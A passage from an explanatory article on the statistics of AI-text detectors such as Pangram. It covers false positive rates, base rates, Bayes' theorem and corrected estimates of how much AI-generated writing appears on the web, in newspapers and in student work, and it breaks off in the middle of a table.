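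Larger samples give similar results. Pangram's page about second-language English reports a false positive rate of 0.032% for such writing, against 0.01% overall. The company calls the first figure "not significantly higher", though it is three times as high, a difference of about two extra errors per 10,000 texts. The page also cites a public test by Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI checks to universities. Turnitin's detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of longer texts by non-native writers and 1.3% of those by native writers. The false positive rate varies far more between these two detectors than with the writer's first language. In a small independent test from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reported by eesel, Pangram found no AI text in 40 human-written papers by second-language writers.

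*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available research detectors, none of them commercial, on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers. It tested each document in its original form and as revised by a professional editor. The documents came from the records of Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. The false positive rate covers only documents from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots could have played much part in the writing.

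| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The table shows seven of the 13 detectors. All four that relied on simple measures of word probability, such as log-rank, flagged nearly every manuscript. Binoculars flagged almost none, so a lecturer's choice among these published methods could determine whether almost everyone or almost nobody was accused.

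If non-native phrasing caused these flags, revision by a native-speaking editor should reduce them. Editing more than halved MAGE's false positives, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of the manuscripts after editing than before. The detectors evidently respond to different features of style, and a change that helps a writer with one detector can hurt with another. Park and colleagues had no matching group of manuscripts by native writers, so we can't tell from their rates whether those writers would have been flagged less often. A log-rank detector that flags everything may well flag native academics too.

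A false positive rate near zero isn't enough to recommend a detector either, since a program that never flagged anything would achieve the same. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li therefore fixed the false positive rate and measured how much AI text each detector caught. They tested seven research detectors, including Binoculars, on unfamiliar subjects and models, and found that they performed poorly. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* reports that Patrick Traynor and his colleagues there found commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". That is a sensible default for a university that doesn't know how its detector performs on its own students' writing, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for Pangram if it is meant to cover every product.

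In August 2026, the Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial* applied the argument to African writers. It argued that detectors mistake careful, polished human prose for machine writing because the machines learned their fluency from people. This can be tested by running detectors on articles the magazine published before chatbots. If its house style triggers detectors, they should flag those articles too.

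The blogger Cremieux ran that test, as Whitcomb (2026) recounts in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*. Pangram flagged none of 150 Pan African Review articles from before 2024. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and shot up in 2025 and 2026. Some of the older articles may date from 2023, when writers could already use ChatGPT, but that would only have added flags.

The comparison is useful because all the articles come from the same magazine. It is strong evidence against the idea that Pangram routinely mistakes this kind of African English for AI. But a sample of 150 articles can rule out only error rates above 2%, and it can't rule out that an individual contributor has a style Pangram tends to mistake for AI. Whitcomb also emphasizes that Pangram rated the August article itself 100% AI. That can't settle the argument, because nobody outside knows how the article was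 written and the two sides disagree about how reliable such ratings are. The magazine's other demand, that writers should see the evidence and have a chance to respond, doesn't depend on the error rate.

### Could a detector have memorised old texts?

Control texts are old by design, and so are Pangram's human training texts. The detector might therefore have been trained on some of the control texts, and it might label them human only because it has memorised them. *Scanning for Pangram errors* describes the extreme case, a program that labels every old text it recognises "human" and everything else "AI". That program would make no errors on the old texts it recognises, but it would wrongly flag all new human writing.

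Cremieux put this objection to Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, who said the company had not trained on the Pan African Review. The company's word alone is weak evidence, but there are other ways to check.

For *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the moderator of an online community for romance readers bought 45 old books with no ebook on Amazon and no copy on archive.org, scanned them, and used an AI model to convert the images to text. Pangram divided the result, about 2.9 million words, into 8,029 segments. It labelled one segment AI and three AI-assisted. All four labels fell on text that was not in the books. The AI model had invented tables on blank pages.

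If Pangram depended on memory, it should have flagged these books heavily, but it made no errors on the authors' own words. That rules out error rates above about 0.04% per segment for books of this kind. Some of the books could still have been in a private digital collection, but it's very unlikely that all 45 were. Whitcomb ran a smaller version of the test on two science fiction novels of about 35,000 words each that he wrote years before ChatGPT and never released. Pangram flagged nothing in either. His test covers only one writer's style, but his manuscripts can't have been in anyone's training data.

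A subtler objection is that a detector could recognise the period of a text it has never seen. A mention of 2014, for example, suggests that no chatbot was involved. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the general-purpose models in their study, cited an early date in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. They then changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. For three leading models, at most four of the 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt twice. They did not report this test for Pangram.

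Memorisation is therefore a poor explanation for Pangram's low error rates. But tests on old texts can't measure how detectors treat people who learned to write, or changed how they write, after 2022. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day may pick up its habits, which control texts from 2015 don't contain. Newer texts are hard to use because their origin is usually uncertain. Desai and colleagues tried 1,000 news articles published after the models' release, but had to use Pangram's own labels as the reference, so they could measure only whether other detectors agreed with Pangram. A better test would use new texts written under observation, which are slow and expensive to collect.

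### Texts that raise the error rate

Short texts are harder to judge because they contain fewer clues. In *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count*, Masrour asks whether readers could tell which of two phrases is AI, "a chance to delve into the" or "opportunity to delve into this". Pangram doesn't accept texts under 50 words. For texts of 50 to 99 words, version 4 has a false positive rate of about 0.02% and misses about 1.5% of AI texts, according to Whitcomb's reading of the company's technical report. Both rates are still low, but they are four to five times the headline rates.

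Formulaic writing leaves a person few choices, so human and machine versions look more alike. Masrour and colleagues warn that false positives are more common on bullet-point lists, instructions, technical manuals, tables of contents, reference sections, templated writing and dense mathematics. They advise removing headers, footers and assignment instructions before scanning a text. In one case eesel quotes, a flagged text passed as human after the user deleted three bullet symbols and changed no words. This is only an anecdote, but anyone can easily repeat the check on a flagged text.

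Machine translation makes it unclear what counts as an error. If a scholar writes a paper in Korean and runs it through Google Translate, the English wording comes from a machine, though the ideas are the scholar's. Masrour and colleagues count a flag on such a text as a false positive and give a rate of 0.17%, against 0.02% for academic writing in English. The 0.17% is one flagged text out of 600, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their false positive count because they suspected that some involved machine translation.

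The main problem with texts in other languages is missed AI writing. eesel reports that Pangram 4's false positive rate stayed below 0.04% in every language the company listed, but that it missed 3.2% of AI texts in Persian and 5.3% in Urdu. A flag on an Urdu article may be about as reliable as one on an English article, but a "human" verdict is less reliable.

The same is true in the weeks after a new AI model appears. When Pangram announced version 3.3 in May 2026, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. Updates can reduce such misses. Version 3.3.2, the one Epoch AI tested, missed 5.1% of text from the Gemini family in Pangram's own tests, and version 4 missed 0.5%, according to eesel. Pangram also reports that newer models are no harder to detect than older ones, but that finding covers models it had already collected text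 from, and an essay written last week may come from a model it hasn't.

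## What a flag means at different base rates

If a detector flags a student's essay, the probability that AI wrote it depends on the detector's error rates and the base rate. The base rate here is the share of submitted essays that are AI-generated.

### Counting 10,000 essays

Schnell uses the example of a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of human ones. Suppose a university runs it on 10,000 essays, of which 100 (1%) are AI-generated. The detector flags 95 of those, along with 495 of the 9,900 human essays. Only 95 of the 590 flagged essays, or about 16%, are AI-generated.

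Now suppose half of the 10,000 essays are AI-generated. The detector catches 4,750 of the 5,000 AI essays and wrongly flags 250 of the 5,000 human ones. This time 95% of its flags are right.

Both calculations use the same detector, but the base rate differs. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 human essays for every AI essay. The detector flags 5% of the human essays and 95% of the AI essays, which comes to about five false flags for every correct one. A lecturer who knows only that the detector is "95% accurate" can't tell whether a flagged student probably used AI or probably didn't.

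### The formula

The same count works for any detector. Write π for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate. Of *N* texts, π*N* are AI-generated, and the detector flags π*sN* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are human, and it flags (1 − π)*fN* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

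This is Bayes' theorem, the general rule for reasoning from an observation back to its cause, applied to a yes-or-no test. Doctors use the same formula to interpret a positive test for a rare disease.

The table applies it to OpenAI's published figures for its 2023 classifier, an invented detector, and Pangram's own figures for version 4, as The Decoder reports them. The last two rows keep Pangram 4's sensitivity but raise the false positive rate to 0.03% and 0.6%, the highest rates consistent with finding no false positives in the tests by Desai and colleagues and Epoch AI.

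| Detector | *s* | *f* | Flags that are right at a base rate of 0.1% | at 1% | at 10% | at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 26% | 9% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 74.3% |
| Invented detector | 95% | 1% | 8.7% | 49.0% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| Pangram 4, company's figures | 99.66% | 0.0041% | 96.1% | 99.6% | 99.96% | 99.996% |
| Pangram, *f* = 0.03% | 99.66% | 0.03% | 76.9% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
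| Pangram, *f* = 0.6% | 99.66% | 0.6% | 14.3% | 62.7% | 94.9% | 99.4% |

OpenAI's classifier would have been a poor basis for an accusation at almost any base rate. Even if half the texts had been AI-generated, a quarter of its flags would have been wrong.

The Pangram rows show how much a flag's reliability depends on the false positive rate, which is hard to measure precisely. At a base rate of 1%, Pangram's flags are right 99.6% of the time by the company's figures, but only about 63% of the time if the true false positive rate is 0.6%, as in the bottom row. That 0.6% is an upper bound, and larger samples of ordinary prose have given much lower ones. But it is close to the rate measured for some kinds of writing, such as version 3.3's 0.49% on human poems. If version 4 does no better on poems, a poetry magazine that receives few AI-generated ones should expect its flags to be about as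 reliable as those in the bottom row.

When half the texts are AI-generated, more than 99% of flags are right in all three Pangram rows. But the number of people wrongly flagged still differs greatly between rows, since 0.6% of flags are wrong in the bottom row, compared with about 0.004% using the company's figures.

Sensitivity matters much less. If Pangram 4 caught only half of all AI texts, the share of its flags that are right would fall from 99.6% to 99.2% at a 1% base rate. The detectors in Epoch AI's test often missed AI text written in imitation of a particular author. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch all AI writing, but it gives little reason to distrust a flag.

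A detector's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, can't replace this calculation. The linguist Emily Bender warns in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026) that accuracy depends heavily on the mix of texts in the test. In a collection with 1% AI text, for example, OpenAI's classifier would have judged about 90% of texts correctly, because it left 91% of human texts unflagged, but fewer than 3% of its flags would have been right. A program that never flagged anything would have been 99% accurate on the same collection.

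### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The formula is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that a text is AI-generated, before anyone runs a detector. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives

π*s* / ((1 − π)*f*) = π/(1 − π) × *s*/*f*

The odds after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For Schnell's detector, the ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. At a base rate of 1%, the odds after a flag are 19 to 99, or 16%. At a base rate of 50%, they are 19 to 1, or 95%.

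It also helps to run the calculation backwards and ask how common AI writing must be before a flag deserves a given amount of trust. Half of all flags are wrong when π*s* equals (1 − π)*f*, which happens at a base rate of

π = *f* / (*f* + *s*)

For 99 flags in 100 to be right, the base rate must be 99*f* / (99*f* + *s*).

| Detector | Likelihood ratio | Half of flags are wrong at a base rate of | 99% of flags are right at a base rate of |
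|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2.9 | 25.7% | 97.2% |
| Schnell's example | 19 | 5% | 83.9% |
| Invented detector | 95 | 1.0% | 51.0% |
| Pangram, *f* = 0.6% | 166 | 0.6% | 37.3% |
| Pangram, *f* = 0.03% | 3,322 | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| Pangram 4, company's figures | about 24,300 | 0.004% | 0.4% |

If a detector catches nearly all AI text, its break-even base rate, at which half its flags are wrong, is almost the same as its false positive rate. For example, if it wrongly flags one human text in 200, most of its flags are wrong when fewer than about one text in 200 is AI-generated.

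When the base rate is zero, every flag is a false positive, whatever the detector's likelihood ratio. For example, a flag on the US Constitution must be wrong because language models did not exist in 1787.

A result of "human" has a likelihood ratio too. It is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), the share of AI texts the detector misses divided by the share of human texts it correctly doesn't flag. For OpenAI's classifier this was 0.81, so a "human" result hardly changed the odds. In a collection that was half AI-generated, an unflagged text still had a 45% chance of being AI-generated. Pangram 4's ratio is about 0.003 by the company's figures, but the detector is much weaker against someone trying to avoid detection. A quarter of Epoch AI's imitations of scientists got past Pangram 3.3.2. If half of a journal's submissions were like those imitations, about one in five of the unflagged submissions would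 be AI-generated.

Readers often run a text through a second detector. They can multiply the two likelihood ratios, but only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested this on 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022, using Binoculars and an open model from Pangram. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false positives were independent, so a flag from both is much stronger evidence than a flag from either one.

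Two detectors from the same company can miss many of the same texts. On a benchmark of AI texts, the commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Pangram's open model had missed, but only 4% of those it had caught. The study left Pangram 4 out of its main estimates because including it would have counted the same evidence twice. Two "human" results from Pangram's models are therefore weaker evidence than multiplying their ratios would suggest.

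### Adjusting a calibrated score

A flag discards information, since a text that barely crosses the threshold gets the same flag as one far above it. A well-calibrated score keeps more of the evidence, but it has built into it the base rate of the texts the company used for calibration.

Suppose a detector's scores are calibrated probabilities on a collection in which half the texts are AI-generated, and it gives an essay 98%. A probability of 98% is odds of 49 to 1. The odds before the test were even, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where 5% of essays are AI-generated, the starting odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 49 gives odds of 49 to 19, or a probability of about 72%. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 49 to 99, or about 33%, so the essay would more likely be human than AI-generated.

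If the original collection was not evenly split, the reader has to remove its base rate before putting in the new one:

new odds = odds from the score × (odds from the new base rate ÷ odds from the old base rate)

Here is what scores calibrated on an evenly split collection become elsewhere.

| Base rate where the text came from | A score of 90% becomes | A score of 98% becomes | A score of 99.9% becomes |
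|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 33% | 91% |
| 5% | 32% | 72% | 98% |
| 20% | 69% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 97% | 99.5% | 99.97% |

At a base rate of 1%, an essay that scores 98% is probably human-written and one that scores 99.9% is probably AI-generated, even though the difference looks trivial on a results page.

The adjustment gives the wrong answer if the score was not calibrated. In the earlier calibration table, detector B's scores of about 95% were right only 80% of the time. Adjusting its 95% to a base rate of 5% gives 50%, while adjusting the true 80% gives 17%.

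Correcting for the base rate also assumes that only the proportions of human and AI texts have changed, and that both kinds of text resemble those used to calibrate the detector. If a company calibrated its detector on web articles and a teacher uses it on lab reports, the human texts are of a different kind, and the correction can't account for that.

None of this applies to Pangram's headline percentage, which is a share of the text and so contains no base rate to remove.

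### Reading the error rate backwards

The most common mistake with these numbers is to read "1 in 10,000 human texts is flagged" as "1 in 10,000 flags is wrong". Even a moderator who scanned 45 old books for false positives makes it, writing in *Scanning for Pangram errors* that because Pangram's error rate is 1 in 10,000, text it labels AI has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human.

The error rate is the probability that the detector flags a text if a person wrote it, but the moderator mistook it for the probability that a person wrote a text if the detector flags it. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor commits it by arguing that because only one innocent person in a million would match the DNA at the scene, the defendant has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent.

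How much harm the mistake does depends on the base rate. Take a detector that wrongly flags 1 human text in 10,000 and catches 98% of AI texts, roughly the sensitivity that eesel lists for Pangram 3:

- if half the texts are AI-generated, about 1 flag in 9,800 is wrong;
- if 1% are, about 1 flag in 100 is wrong;
- if 0.1% are, about 1 flag in 11 is wrong.

The backwards reading is nearly correct for an evenly split collection, but only by coincidence. The moderator describes an onslaught of unlabelled AI books, so the mistake probably matters little in that community. The same sentence would be badly misleading about a publisher's backlist from 2023, when few novels could have been AI-generated.

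A Hacker News commenter cited by eesel gives an example with 50 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. One flag in 6 is wrong, but the false positive rate could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 wrong flags imply about 100,000 human texts, so the 50 AI-generated texts the detector caught would be only about 0.05% of the texts it checked. Statisticians call the share of flags that are wrong the false discovery rate, which equals 1 minus the positive predictive value. It changes with each customer's mix of human and AI-generated texts, so detector companies can't publish a single figure for it.

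Schnell's 16% depends on a false positive rate of 5%, which he chose to illustrate the arithmetic, so critics of detectors are mistaken if they treat it as a fact about detectors in general. That rate is about 1,200 times the one Pangram reports for version 4. With Pangram's reported rate and a base rate of 1%, the 16% becomes more than 99%.

### The case that most flags are correct

In *Most People Flagged By Pangram Are Using AI To Write*, Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz (2026) defends the detector on statistical grounds. The claim in his title follows from Bayes' theorem if the false positive rate is low and AI writing is reasonably common. It can still hold when the estimates of both rates are off by a lot.

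Most flags are wrong only if the false positive rate exceeds π*s*/(1 − π). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. At that base rate and a sensitivity of 97%, most flags would be wrong only if the false positive rate were above 31%. Even at a base rate of 1%, the false positive rate would need to be close to 1%, far more than any large test of Pangram on ordinary English prose has found.

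You can also put an upper limit on the share of flags that are wrong without knowing the base rate. If a detector with a false positive rate of *f* flags a share *F* of all the texts in some place, its wrong flags make up at most a share *f* of all those texts. So at most *f*/*F* of its flags are wrong.

The discussion forum LessWrong, which uses Pangram to screen newcomers' posts, has published figures that can be used in this calculation. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, reports running Pangram on 1,226 passages that 658 authors had posted on the site before 2020. Ruby picked passages that seemed likely to trigger the detector, hoping to win a prize for finding a false positive, but found none. By the rule of three, that puts the false positive rate on such writing below about 0.24%. In samples from 2026, Pangram flagged 74% of posts by new users and 6%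 of posts by established ones. At most about 0.3% of the flags on new users' posts should therefore be wrong, and at most about 4% of those on established users' posts. The 4% figure is uncertain because it is based on only about five flagged posts out of 80. If Pangram flagged 2% of all established users' posts, up to 12% of those flags could be wrong.

Economics papers show a similar jump. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found that Pangram flagged almost none of the 2022 papers from the preprint server arXiv or the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Among recent papers, it flagged at least one 300-word passage in almost half of those from arXiv and about a quarter of those from the NBER. A long paper gives a detector many chances to make a mistake, but that doesn't explain the jump, because the 2022 papers gave it just as many.

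*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used a different detector, GPTZero, and got much the same result. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three application rounds before ChatGPT. In 2025, it labelled at least one essay from 56% of applicants as AI-written with high confidence, although the programme forbade AI use. Each applicant submitted five essays, so even if GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of human essays, the rate Jabarian and Imas measured, only about 3.5% of honest applicants would have had an essay flagged by mistake. At that rate, at least 94% of the flagged applicants had sent an AI-written essay.

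In places like these, there is very strong evidence that most flags are correct. Some flags may be false positives that have become more common since 2022 because people now write more like chatbots. But for this to explain most flags, the detectors' false positive rates would have had to rise from near zero to tens of percent within about three years, and on LessWrong they would have had to rise far more for newcomers than for established users.

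### Which numbers the two sides dispute

The people in this argument disagree about the false positive rate for these texts, the base rate for these writers, and what should count as AI writing, but none of them disputes Bayes' theorem.

Bender is suspicious of a Pangram case study that reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays. She writes that in her field, perfect results usually mean a flawed test, for example one whose texts were also in the training data. But zero errors would not be unusual here, because a detector that wrongly flags one text in 24,000 would average about one error on that many essays and make none about a third of the time. Her suspicion about the training data is harder to dismiss because the essays are a public collection, though the test on scanned books makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for Pangram's low error rates in general.

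Her side has better evidence in what happened to Pangram's open model. The researchers behind *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on English benchmark texts. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of pages in English only and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The wrong flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the model was reacting to page templates and not to anyone's prose. With the model's sensitivity of about 72% on fully AI-generated English text and a base rate of 24%, the share of flags that are right would be:

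| False positive rate | Where it comes from | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Benchmark texts | 96% |
| 4.5% | Web pages in English only | 83% |
| 28.5% | Bilingual web pages | 44% |

Anyone who trusted the benchmark would have expected 4% of flags to be wrong, but on bilingual pages more than half would have been. The researchers also ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 1,593 of the pages that the open model had wrongly flagged, and it marked no part of any of them as AI. Still, the open model's errors justify the critics' demand that a detector be tested on writing like that of the person whose work it checks.

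The dispute about base rates is mostly about which group a writer belongs to. The 24% figure for web pages covers dog-walking services as well as newspapers, and in the same study it was 11.6% for the most widely linked sites and 27.5% for the least. On LessWrong, Pangram flags newcomers about twelve times as often as established users, though both post under the same rules. A defender who applies a figure for the whole web to a novelist with a long record of publication may therefore be using a base rate that is far too high, while a critic who assumes 1% for anonymous submissions in 2026 is probably using one that is too low.

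Even if the two sides agreed on the numbers, they could disagree about which flags are wrong. Desai and colleagues included documents that a person wrote from AI's ideas. Pangram 4.1 misclassified the prose of 4.0% of these, compared with 0.1% of documents whose ideas and prose were both human. Suppose that 10% of the texts in a collection are AI-generated and that people wrote the rest from AI's ideas. About 27% of flags would then be on texts written by people. Those flags are false positives if the charge is that AI generated the text, but many readers would call them correct if the charge is that the person used AI to write, as in Meyerowitz-Katz's title.

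If Pangram flags a prize-winning short story as AI-generated, someone defending the flag might assume a false positive rate of 0.03% and a base rate of 10%, and conclude that the flag is 99.7% likely to be right. A critic might reply that the largest independent test on fiction, Jabarian and Imas's 1,000 novel excerpts, can't rule out a false positive rate of 0.3%, and that perhaps only 1% of prize-winning authors would risk submitting AI-written work. On those assumptions, the flag is 77% likely to be right, which would mean nearly one false accusation for every three correct ones. Testing a few thousand more short stories known to be human-written would narrow the range for the false positive rate. The base rate is harder to settle, because no one can count the AI-written entries directly.

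## How to estimate the share of AI writing in a population

Estimates of a base rate come from asking writers about their AI use, counting the papers or articles that disclose it, and running a detector over a large collection of texts. Any of these estimates can be badly wrong if it measures something other than the share of AI-generated text.

### Surveys and disclosures

A survey's estimate of AI use depends on which uses of AI it covers. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a 2025 survey found that more than half of journalists use AI to edit their work, but only about a third use it to generate text. The editing figure would be a poor base rate for judging whether a chatbot wrote an article.

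People may also admit in a survey to AI use that they don't disclose in their published work. Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* lists a 2023 survey of 416 researchers that found rates of 37% for AI use in manuscripts and 14% for disclosure.

Disclosure rates vary widely between fields. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* gives 17% for biology preprints. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 research papers published since 2023, only 76 of which disclosed using AI writing tools. Among the papers suspected of using such tools, only one in 40 disclosed it.

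Undisclosed AI writing makes a disclosure rate too low as a base rate, but the rate can also be too high, because many disclosures have nothing to do with the prose. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts and to help with the bibliography, and that all of the writing is human. A count of disclosures would include his essay, but a correct detector would classify it as human. In Abrishami's August figures for mathematics, only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, and even that could mean a proof rather than any of the text. Someone therefore has to read the statements, as De Bie (2026) did by hand in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* for a week of new submissions in two areas of mathematics, noting whether each paper had an AI statement and what it covered.

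### Correcting a detector's count

Running a detector over a whole collection avoids relying on writers' candour, but the share of texts it flags is not yet the base rate. It includes some human texts and leaves out some AI texts. With a base rate π, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the detector flags a share

*F* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

Solving for π gives

true share = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

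Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90% checks 10,000 texts. If it flags 9% of them, the true share of AI texts is (9 − 1)/(90 − 1), or about 9%. The correction changes almost nothing because the detector misses 90 AI texts and wrongly flags 91 human ones, so the errors nearly cancel out. If it flags only 2%, the true share is (2 − 1)/(90 − 1), or about 1.1%, and 99 of the 200 flagged texts are human.

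A small headline figure is also much more sensitive to a mistake in *f*:

| False positive rate | True share if 9% are flagged | True share if 2% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 8.0% | 0% |

When a detector flags few human texts and misses many AI ones, the correction raises the estimate. The detector maker unslop (2026) scored 12,750 arXiv papers, with the threshold set so that 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022 were above it. The detector flagged about a third of new papers. According to the company, it catches 85% of AI-written academic text, which would put the true share at about 39%. The company scored the first version of every paper to keep later revisions out of the older samples, and it scored the full text because it had seen papers score under 20% on the abstract and over 70% on the body.

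### Five million web pages

The most careful estimate for a large population comes from the October 2026 study *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. They sampled 20,000 sites from each of 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, which gave them 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of text. They counted a page as AI if a language model had generated or edited its text.

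Thirty of the snapshots date from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, so the researchers treated nearly all flags on those pages as false positives. Pangram's open model, the study's main detector, had an intended false positive rate of 1%, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual pages in these snapshots. Anyone who used 1% in the correction formula, along with the model's sensitivity of 72%, would have concluded that 39% of the bilingual pages were AI-generated before ChatGPT existed.

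To check whether some of those old pages really contained AI text, the researchers ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 670 random pages from each control crawl. It flagged 2 of the 20,100 pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model flagged. This supports treating the open model's flags as errors, though both detectors come from the same company. Pangram gave the researchers free credits to run its software, but they say the company had no part in their decisions.

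The correction was a more elaborate version of the formula. The researchers estimated a separate false positive rate for each kind of page, grouping pages by language, length, domain ending and how widely other sites link to them. They estimated sensitivity from collections of known AI text, leaving out one that Pangram had used to train the open model. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from about 72% to 90% and made the final estimate about a fifth too low. They also ran Binoculars, a detector based on word probabilities, on the English and bilingual pages. Finally, they weighted each kind of page by its share of the archive.

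For August 2026 they estimated that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The figure was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Since January 2025 the overall share had grown by about eight percentage points a year, so a base rate for the web goes out of date quickly.

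The interval understates the uncertainty. The researchers refitted their model under 16 other sets of assumptions. Most gave estimates between 22% and 24%, but assuming that the detectors' error rates had not changed since 2021 gave 27.7%. The estimate for pages without English is weaker than the one for English pages, because only one detector scored them and it detected just 36% of known AI text in other languages.

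### American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers* ran Pangram 2.0 on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. University of Maryland researchers led the study, and two of Pangram's founders are co-authors. Pangram labelled 17,059 of the articles (9.1%) as AI-generated or mixed. The researchers examined 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, and only 7 disclosed any use of AI, so a base rate taken from disclosures would have been close to zero.

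The study cites a false positive rate of 0.001% on news text, measured by Pangram itself, which would make about 2 of the 17,059 flags false. The researchers' own control texts suggest a higher rate. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal had published before December 2022. At a rate of 0.001%, the expected number of false flags would be 0.05.

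Five in 5,029 is a false positive rate of 0.10%, with a 95% interval of 0.04% to 0.23%. At 0.10%, about 170 of the 17,059 flags would be false, or 1% of them; at 0.23%, about 390 would be, or a little over 2%. For half of the flags to be wrong, Pangram would need to flag almost 5% of human-written articles. The 9.1% is therefore a sound estimate of how many articles contained AI text that Pangram can detect, provided that its false positive rate on local news is similar to its rate on opinion pieces in national papers. There was no equally large control set of old local articles.

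The study also covered 44,803 opinion pieces that the same three papers published between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged 0.96% of them, or about 430. *Third-Party Pangram Evaluations* (Akinode, 2025), on the company's site, gives the number as 219 articles, but 219 is the study's count of writers with at least one flagged piece. At a false positive rate of 0.10%, Pangram should have wrongly flagged about 45 pieces, or one in ten of those it flagged. The interval for the rate allows for about 18 to 100 false flags. Using the mistaken figure of 219 articles would raise the share of false flags from one in ten to one in five.

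Pangram labelled most of the flagged opinion pieces "mixed". It labelled only 0.11% of the whole set, about 50 pieces, "AI-generated". That 0.11% is a better starting point than 0.96% for estimating how often a chatbot wrote an entire column.

### One professor's course

A base rate can also be measured locally. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Joseph Reagle ran Pangram on short reading responses from seven years of his course on digital communication, sampling about 50 per term for a total cost of around $30. Pangram flagged none of the 278 responses he counts as written before ChatGPT. By the rule of three, the false positive rate on this kind of student writing is below about 1.1%.

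| Term | Responses flagged as AI or mixed |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 6% |
| Fall 2023 | 6% |
| Spring 2024 | 26% |
| Spring 2025 | 18% |
| Fall 2025 | 42% |
| Spring 2026 | 6% |

With 50 responses a term, these figures are rough, and the 42% could plausibly be anything from about 30% to 55%. But the control texts come from the same course and kind of assignment, so they match better than any company's benchmark. Even if the false positive rate were as high as 1.1%, at most about one in 40 flags from fall 2025 would be wrong.

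In spring 2026 Reagle told his students that he was running Pangram on every response, gave zeros for AI-written work and required a link to each text's version history. The flagged share fell to 6%. He doesn't know whether his students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it, and he can't use the correction formula to find out, because it needs a value for sensitivity. If 42% of responses had still been AI-written, Pangram would have had to miss about six out of seven to flag only 6%. That seems unlikely for an entire class, but some hiding is quite possible. The class had also changed, because an unprecedented number of students dropped Reagle's courses in the first week, after he explained the policy.

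### Choosing the population

Every text belongs to many populations, each with its own base rate. For example, a guest column in the Washington Post from August 2025 is a web page, a newspaper article, an opinion piece and one of its author's works. The table uses figures from the newspaper study to show how much the choice of population matters. The last column is based on an assumed false positive rate of 0.10% throughout.

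| Population | Share flagged | Flags that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All newspapers, summer 2025 | 9.1% | about 1% |
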